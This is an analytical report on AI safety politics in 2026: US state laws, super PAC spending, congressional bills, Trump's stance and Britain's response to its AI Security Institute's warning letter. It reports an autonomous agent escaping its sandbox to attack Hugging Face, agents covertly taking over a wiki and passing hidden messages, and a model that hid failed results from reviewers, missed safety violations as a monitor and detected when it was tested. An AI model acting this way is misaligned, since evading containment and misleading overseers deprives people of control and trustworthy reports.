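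Illinois brought the audits back in SB 315. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reports that legislators amended the bill after advice or requests from the state's emergency agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. One Republican had pointed out that the earlier text would have allowed his next-door neighbour to be an auditor. The American Innovators Network objected that audits would be expensive for start-ups, although only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need them.

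OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, testified for the Illinois bill. It wanted the states to agree on one standard. OpenAI and Anthropic could also support these laws without changing much, because the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, according to New York's legislators. A better criticism of the laws than regulatory capture is that companies helped to decide how little they would have to do. Regulatory capture is a poor description because the heaviest duties fall on the largest companies and not on small ones.

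### Two networks of political money

The fight over state laws also moved into elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, a political action committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns if it does not coordinate with candidates. It wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors.

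The group announced it had raised more than $125 million, but its federal filings for 2025 showed $50.1 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). A linked nonprofit does not have to name its donors, so outsiders can't fully account for the difference.

Public First, launched a few months later, wanted stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm told Axios that it received $20 million from Anthropic early in 2026 and had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC. Staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave over $2 million, according to Axios (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), so some OpenAI employees were funding opposition to a group that OpenAI's president financed.

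Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions on the condition that none of the money went towards elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's other costs frees other donors' money for campaigns.

Both networks spent the most on the race of Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. In the Democratic primary of June 2026, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that voters rejected AI safety.

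After that race both sides grew cautious. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two sides' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. In November, most of the Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost. By then AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 seats. Campaign watchers told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger, above all about data centres and jobs. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen ended a list of grievances with AI systems that their makers say will "maybe kill us all".

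The administration's supporters saw the safety side's money as the real scandal. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "sophisticated regulatory capture". The Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group, repeats the charge in *The $43 Billion Machine*, which describes a network of donors around effective altruism and Anthropic. But $37.8 billion of that money is pledged for the future, and the rest includes charitable grants on every subject. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both networks as one problem. It counts more than $180 million given to political groups by AI developers and their leading figures, and argues that such spending drowns out ordinary voters.

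### The models of spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The UK AI Security Institute later reported that it was the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network. Officials who had dismissed talk of superintelligence now saw a company withhold its own product because of a danger that their security services already understood.

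The White House's position shifted within weeks. In May Trump floated a second executive order, which would tell developers how to report powerful models to federal officials. Sixteen months earlier he had revoked an order that required reports on large models. In Springfield, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project testified that three leading companies had found in their own tests that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 that week. Mythos made the bill harder to dismiss as science fiction, though it doesn't explain why the bill existed, since the bill followed the Californian and New York laws.

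These reactions were to misuse, which security officials had always found the easiest form of the claim to accept. An accident in July was closer to loss of control. OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent it was testing had left its secure test area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent was reportedly outside for a week before OpenAI noticed, and by then somebody had already told the FBI. The incident supports the claim that developers can lose track of a system, but it does not show that they could permanently lose control of one, because the agent did limited damage and people stopped it.

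In Washington, members of both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that month. In March, Sobel's amendment had proposed a power to shut down AI systems, and ControlAI's staff had by then briefed 18 members of Congress, but an off switch is such an obvious idea that the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. In London, ControlAI still reported the support of more than 125 lawmakers, the figure it had reached in early May. Most had signed before Mythos, since the campaign had passed 100 the previous December.

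The agent's escape got less news coverage than the campaigners expected. Berger told Ahmed that she "could not believe how far down" she had to scroll to find reports of it.

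## Congress and the White House after the September 2026 resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after a job at OpenAI. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". PBS News Hour opened its next broadcast with the resignation, and by then the post had more than 70 million views.

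### A warning from inside the company

Coxon's warning was an old one, but it spread much further than earlier versions (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). One reason is that people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied, "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. Hubinger and Marks were describing their current employer, whereas Geoffrey Hinton had left Google before he spoke freely in 2023. Until then, Anthropic had largely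 escaped the public criticism aimed at OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the post had over 110 million views within days. X counts a view whenever it displays a post to someone, so fewer than 110 million people saw it, and many of them will have scrolled past.

Coxon made a claim about what "the people building AI" believe, and Hubinger replied using "we". Their posts are good evidence that some senior safety staff at one company think there is a real chance of extinction, but weaker evidence of what everyone else building AI believes, because people who fear catastrophe are more likely to choose safety work. Coxon also said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit to fear in private, a claim outsiders cannot check.

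Some commentators suspected that the warnings were marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a value of up to $2 trillion. Coxon had left two months before his shares would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This answers the charge against Coxon but not against Hubinger, who stayed. Still, a warning that a company has no plan for controlling its future product is unlikely to attract investors. On 14 September, AI-related stocks fell worldwide after industry leaders called for slower development (Rozen, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

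News outlets now had to explain p(doom) to people who had never heard of it. Axios explained that "doom" covers several paths to catastrophe, including misuse, loss of control and runaway self-improvement. It also listed estimates of above 10% from Hubinger, 10% to 20% from Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hubinger's and Amodei's figures are not directly comparable, because Hubinger meant extinction within ten years and Amodei meant the chance that things go "really, really badly".

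Axios also asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison explains why the number alarmed people, since nobody would board a plane on those terms, but it also makes the number look firmer than it is. Aircraft engineers can draw on records of millions of flights, whereas Axios noted that a researcher's 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

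A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

### Who responded in Congress

Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described the reaction in Congress as broader than the response to earlier warnings from company staff, with Democrats leading and a smaller number of Republicans joining them. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) described dozens of lawmakers promoting new proposals. But most of the actual bills were older than Coxon's post.

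| Proposal | Lawmakers | First public | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | September 2025 | Introduced |
| Frontier AI Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Mid-2026 | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | 23 July 2026 | Introduced |
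| Senate bill on the gravest risks | John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | July 2026, as talks | Unpublished draft in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | 3 September 2026 | Introduced |
| Special session on AI | Anna Paulina Luna (Republican) | 9 September 2026 | Request to the Speaker |
| AI select committee | Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | September 2026 | Idea for the next Congress |

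None of these proposals had become law by early December.

Lieu and Moran's bill would require developers to build in an off switch that a person can operate, and would let the federal government order a dangerous system shut down. Fines could reach $20 million a day, according to a news report reposted by Lieu's office. In 2024 Lieu said he would need to know which specific harm a law was meant to prevent. The July break-in at Hugging Face gave him an example, and he introduced the bill two days after the news broke. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a second report on his office's website, quotes him as saying that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

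Obernolte had also changed. He had rejected licensing in 2024 but was now promoting a broad AI bill with Trahan. In Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), Trahan called the Hugging Face attack a preview of "catastrophic risk." Trahan wanted federal standards that balanced innovation with safety, so Obernolte could support the bill without accepting the forecast of extinction.

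After Coxon's post, these sponsors pushed harder for their existing bills. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on theirs, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". They said they wanted the vote because swarms of AI agents had hacked into public websites.

Luna, from Florida, wanted a special session of Congress on AI and the country's future. Senator Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Lieu had privately suggested the same kind of committee to House Democratic leaders. Some Democrats feared that a select committee would take work from existing committees, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, published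 a five-step plan that included certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.

The lawmakers who called for action also had very different ideas of the danger. Moran, who wanted an off switch, also wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Reps. Russell Fry, a Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses that would work on a federal framework. A count of lawmakers who responded to the warning would group all three with Sanders, who wanted to stop the most advanced work altogether.

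### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders had already announced his proposal to ban superintelligent AI on 3 September, five days before Coxon's resignation. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban. He and Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the bill on 23 September. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would create a new cabinet department, the Department of Artificial Intelligence.

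Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, set out its main provisions:

- nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence;
- advanced AI development pauses until the new department is running and has clear rules for reviewing models;
- the department, advised by a board of AI experts, monitors the most capable systems and supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities;
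- companies that break the ban face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution, and individuals face up to 20 years in prison;
- the United States seeks international agreements, and uses tools such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

Under one of the summary's two definitions, a superintelligence is a system that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. Paul Christiano described this takeover in Toronto two months later. The federal bill describes the safety community's worst case much more plainly than Biden's executive order and the state laws, which had referred only to models that evade human control.

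Under the other definition, a system qualifies if its abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. This is a much lower threshold than superintelligence usually implies, and it is closer to artificial general intelligence, which several companies are openly trying to build.

The bill also covers abilities that might lead to superintelligence, which the libertarian magazine Reason calls "precursor" traits in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's office had given subverting shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous ability, and the later summary adds unauthorised cyberattacks. Reason objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits, so the bill would punish companies today for what later systems might do.

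The objection has some merit. OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in July, and Sanders cites such events as the reason to act. A defender of the bill could answer that an ability to attack computers or resist shutdown is dangerous now, whatever it leads to. But that answer better supports removing the ability, as the summary proposes, than treating the whole system as a forerunner of superintelligence.

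Sanders wanted the subject raised in the midterm campaign. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). The House was not due to meet again until after the election, so the bill's immediate use was to give candidates a position to support or oppose.

### The Senate talks

Thune, the Senate majority leader, had been negotiating a bill with Klobuchar and Cruz since at least July, and it had a better chance of passing. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who called it the only viable option before 2027. In 2024 Cruz had attacked the RAND Corporation for helping with Biden's order on AI, which he portrayed as a plan to control speech. He now wanted a law against catastrophic risks himself, though the risks he named were biological and nuclear. Coxon had warned of a different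 danger, AI that escapes human control, which rules against misuse might not address.

A Senate aide and lobbyists told Reuters that the draft would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting a "duty of care", meaning that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their models. The negotiators were also discussing how the government might block the release of a model it considered unsafe, a decision the company could challenge in federal court. The American institute that tests models had no such power. In return, the draft would prevent states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. The Senate had rejected a broader block on state laws the year before.

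On 16 September twenty organisations wrote to Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, about the expected framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published the letter. The signatories wanted mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government instead of by the companies themselves. They also asked Congress to leave states free to pass stricter laws. The Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm signed, as did Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signatories wrote that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", which a consumer group could endorse without predicting the end of humanity.

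OpenAI also asked for mandatory national rules. The day after Coxon's post, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now." The request is more specific than the extinction statement Sam Altman signed in 2023, but it does not show that OpenAI would accept rules it disliked. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted that OpenAI based its proposal on requirements it says it already meets, while a political group funded by OpenAI's president was fighting state regulation.

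On 10 September, Gold's sources thought the senators might introduce their bill the following week. On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for acting before the midterms as "essentially shut". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by the end of the month the talks had stalled and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

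### The Speaker, the sceptics and the president

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, controlled what the House voted on. When Coxon's post appeared, the House had four working days left before a six-week recess that would run past the election. Johnson scheduled a bill on data centres and gave no sign of planning anything broader. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, said that even the industry wanted regulation and that Johnson didn't care. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, wanted AI to be a top priority in the next Congress.

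Some Democrats were unconvinced too. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and thought that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to learn about AI when another panel could do it.

President Donald Trump went further than Johnson, writing on Truth Social on 14 September that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. His AI adviser, David Sacks, had suggested a motive the year before, when he accused Anthropic of seeking rules for its own advantage. Also on 14 September, Trump said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies,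 which suggested that he would not sign a new law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) listed his opposition among the obstacles to a deal.

Eight days later he took the argument to the United Nations General Assembly, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, quotes him as saying that the people who once predicted everyone would be dead in 12 years from global warming were now saying that "AI is going to kill us all". The climate report he had in mind, published by the UN in 2018, said that warming would pass an agreed threshold in about 12 years, not that everyone would be dead by then. The people raising the alarm that September were mostly AI researchers, not climate scientists, so even a failed climate forecast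 would be little evidence about their judgement.

Trump also announced that AI would now officially be called "super intelligence". He disliked the word "artificial" because it "makes it sound fake" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He used the new name for all AI, not just machines that surpass people. Anyone counting mentions of superintelligence in speeches or news from that month on will have to separate his meaning from the one in Sanders's bill.

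Trump said that "we have to be careful", but that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had just asked for AI development at a responsible pace and a ban on killer robots, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted global standards. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, complained that Guterres had turned the problem into a science-fiction film and Trump had turned it into a "nonissue". He thought the useful argument was about which mechanisms keep powerful autonomous systems under control.

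### October to December

The Federal Trade Commission took the strongest federal action that autumn, using powers it already had. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios, and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and could change how the company designs its models.

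The commission had begun its inquiry in the summer, so Coxon's resignation did not cause it. The inquiry fits Trump's view that existing law is enough. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a company misdescribing its safeguards. It can use this authority to compel answers, which the government cannot do through its voluntary testing arrangements. The authority does not give officials a general power to decide whether a model is too dangerous to build.

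Democrats won the midterm elections in November. Axios had noted in September that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres before most of them heard that it might cause human extinction, so the result is poor evidence that voters feared extinction. The win made Morelle's promise easier to test, because his party would have more say over what Congress considered.

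Casar began to look for a proposal more likely to pass. In November he named a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported. Such a ban would be narrower than one on superintelligence and would target the step I. J. Good described in 1965. Recursive self-improvement would be hard to define in law, because companies already use AI to write much of their code, and lawmakers would have to decide where ordinary help with programming ends.

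In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged both a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in January 2027, so he and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs, as will the sponsors of the others.

### Whom lawmakers listened to

Sanders set 16 September as the date for a private, hour-long briefing for senators of both parties. It was lawmakers' most open effort to seek the safety community's advice. The announced speakers were Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. None were from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Because this was a briefing and not a hearing, it would leave no public testimony to compare with the bill that followed.

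The Next Web contrasted the event with Schumer's 2023 forums, which it said had asked executives what rules they could accept, but the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also attended the forum on doomsday scenarios. The Next Web also said the three speakers had no direct stake in the rules. Tegmark had no AI product to protect, but his institute had campaigned for a ban on superintelligence since the previous October. Sanders had already announced one, so senators would have needed other speakers to hear the case against a ban.

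The pause and the ban in Sanders's bill are the most likely examples of safety-community proposals reaching official text. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause in 2023 and a ban in 2025. The 2025 statement would have allowed superintelligence once scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it, whereas Sanders wanted a permanent ban. No published draft shows who supplied the bill's language. A bill is also weaker evidence that officials relied on these proposals than a law or an executive order, because two members of Congress can introduce one without persuading anyone else.

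Safety groups had a less visible part in the Senate talks. Advocacy groups and AI companies were both giving congressional staff comments on the unpublished draft, according to Gold. The duty of care resembles the "reasonable care" that California's SB 1047 would have required, but this does not show that safety groups shaped it, since such duties are common in American law and the companies had access to the same staff. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, publicly supported the off-switch bill, according to another report reposted by Congressman Ted Lieu's office, but that does not mean he helped write it.

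There is less to report on staff and commissioned work. Christiano, once head of safety at the government's own institute, joined OpenAI's board and safety committee that September. Congress did not pass the Senate draft, which would have given more work to the Commerce Department, where the institute's remaining researchers are employed. It also did not pass Sanders's bill, which would create an expert board.

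Lawmakers mostly cited incidents and statements by company staff as their reasons for acting. Hawley and Blumenthal cited hacked websites, and Lieu cited OpenAI's own account of the July attack. Sanders had written to three chief executives, using their public statements to argue that they should stop, and his office said the bill would hold the companies "to their words". *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) also traced the new proposals to fears of losing control after the cyber incidents.

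Some AI incidents became known only through the work of safety researchers. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki for two months, and no monitoring system caught it. Two outside researchers found it by searching the internet. Six research groups then reported that the agents had used at least ten other sites to pass messages. A lawmaker who learned about any of this from the news was relying on researchers outside the companies, even without ever speaking to one.

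Relying on company staff is also difficult because companies disagree about one another's beliefs as well as about the danger. On 25 November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, both said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

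Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic added that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. The dispute was about giving up control on purpose. Coxon's post had not discussed this, and a ban on systems that seize power might not prevent it. Altman and Wang run competitors of Anthropic, so a senator trying to learn what Anthropic's staff believe would have to take that into account too.

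## Britain and the European Union, July to December 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Labour had not kept its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI models, and the AI Security Institute could test those models only if the companies agreed. Four months later Burnham told MPs that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and asked other governments to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He wanted to reach that agreement before passing a British law.

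### Questions from MPs

On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the new minister for AI. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what the government had learned from the Hugging Face attack, what companies had to report after such incidents, and whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were enough. She wrote four days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his warning did not prompt her questions.

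Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit. He now chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Anthropic had appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain the agency's chair. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs.

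Like Clifford, two other people who had been close to Downing Street's AI policy in 2023 had taken posts with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. Rishi Sunak had become an adviser to the company in 2025, and Lord Booth-Smith, once Sunak's chief of staff, now ran its policy work for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. These appointments don't show that any of the three favoured Anthropic while in office, but they are a stronger reason to worry about regulatory capture than the 2023 complaint that effective altruists sat on the taskforce.

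On 16 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Narayan how the government planned to regulate AI. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", neither promising a law nor ruling one out. Business Quarter later reported that a parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill that month. Burnham argued for global standards at the United Nations General Assembly, where Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

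### Safety researchers and companies on the same afternoon

Byrne's committee opened a long inquiry into AI on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists four researchers as the first witnesses:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project;
- Aengus Lynch, an AI researcher;
- Steven Adler, a co-founder of Guidelight AI Standards;
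- Geoffrey Irving, formerly a research director at Britain's institute and now chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution.

The MPs heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees say they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, appeared last, alongside two senior civil servants.

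Parliament clearly sought the AI safety community's advice here, and the order of the witnesses gave that advice extra weight because the companies had to answer the outside experts. Those experts had all worked on AI safety, whereas the US Senate's 2023 forum on doomsday scenarios had mixed worried researchers with sceptics. Byrne said afterwards that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

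In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the foreign policy institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argued that people should heed Anthropic's warning but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American AI companies or escalating rivalry with China. This is a more careful version of the older argument about regulatory capture, because it can hold even if the warning is sincere.

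In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose. She wrote that it kept Britain in touch with the United States and China as they developed more powerful agents, but was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Since its founding in 2023, the institute has needed companies' permission to examine their models, which gives it a reason not to antagonise them. But it is of little use to ministers if it plays down what it finds.

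### The institute's letter

On Friday 27 November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British pensions and benefits. Officials took some services offline as a precaution. Three days later, Burnham told MPs that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated the attackers had used AI tools, according to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Investigators had not yet identified the attackers.

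On the Saturday, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated Sunday, de Zoete and the institute's research director, Nate Burnikell, warned Burnham about the growing risks. De Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI and came from politics, although the institute had hired heavily from safety organisations from the start.

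*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that De Zoete and Burnikell told Prime Minister Burnham there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Nick Bostrom's institute had asked the White House to fund research on this problem, known as alignment, in 2016.

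Their other worry was that companies are using AI to build their next models. As AI takes over more of this work, development may speed up while people become less able to check it. De Zoete and Burnikell did not claim to know how far this would go, or whether AI could ever build better AI without people. They concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this.

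They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", as Self (2026) reported in *Burnham*. If they are right, watching for milestones, as the Obama White House planned to do, might not leave enough time to respond.

### The evidence for the warning

Several kinds of evidence lay behind the letter, and they support different parts of its argument.

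The institute had measured how long a cyber task AI could complete by itself. That length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 newer models had cut the doubling time to under five months, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Tasks become almost three times as long in a year at the slower rate and more than five times as long at the faster one. The strongest models released since February were improving faster still. These figures are good evidence that capabilities are growing quickly, but they are more relevant to what attackers could do with AI than to whether AI would escape control.

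Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a figure relevant to AI self-improvement. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI estimated that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic's figure is more relevant, because OpenAI's compares the value of computing with the cost of people and doesn't measure how much of the research the agents did. People were still involved in the work at both companies.

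The most worrying results came from the institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The increase is surprising because developers hope that reading this reasoning will make misbehaviour easier to catch. The reviewer may see a plausible justification and conclude that nothing is wrong. The result matters because companies increasingly need AI to check work that people have no time to read.

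In 85% of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards, so a good result is harder to trust. The institute's main product is test results, so this finding also limits how much the institute can reassure ministers.

### How Burnham used the letter

Burnham took the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister, on 30 November. Near the start he told the chair that he had "something significant to say about AI". He read two passages from it aloud when Byrne asked about AI systems "advancing faster than our ability to keep them safe", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The government published the whole letter that afternoon.

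When Burnham read out the authors' conclusion, he included their statement that they were highly uncertain. His own words were stronger. He told the MPs, "We're at the tipping point", ABC News reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), though in his written statement he said the world was only approaching one. Faisal went further and described the institute as warning that oversight "may already be losing the race", a phrase that, read alone, makes the institute seem more certain than it was.

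News agencies also disagreed about whether the institute's researchers or Burnham had said that AI self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed the words to the institute, while an Associated Press report carried by ABC News attributed them to Burnham.

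Burnham tempered the warning, much as Sunak had in 2023, by saying that it was not "all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist. The official account of his remarks, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), describes the danger as AI that improves itself in ways people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

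This episode is unusually direct evidence that a government relied on safety researchers. The prime minister read out his researchers' conclusion and named its source, whereas in earlier cases the evidence was a list of advisers or a resemblance between two texts. He also gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. The researchers' role therefore included drafting part of the response as well as describing the problem.

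The letter may not have changed Burnham's mind. Byrne mentioned in his question that Burnham had already promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. Officials had probably prepared most of the announcement before the letter arrived, since a government is unlikely to devise an international agreement and a new Cabinet committee in a day. The Prime Minister's Office credited his conversations with the institute and with company heads. He had asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman too.

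The cyberattack made the announcement more urgent. Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But the people who broke into the pensions system were misusing AI, whereas the institute's main conclusion was about losing control of it. A voter could reasonably be frightened by the attack and unconvinced by the argument about self-improvement. Presenting both on the same afternoon made it easy to treat the attack as proof of the argument.

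### The Manchester Compact

Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. He set out four "guardrails" for it, three of which resemble rules that already exist somewhere:

| Guardrail | What Burnham wants | Similar existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | The EU's code of practice makes its signatories assess loss of control |
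| Transparency | Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | California requires reports of most serious incidents within 15 days |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 |
| AI for good | Developers build AI for science and medicine and keep it from "bad actors" | No close equivalent, though several laws cover misuse |

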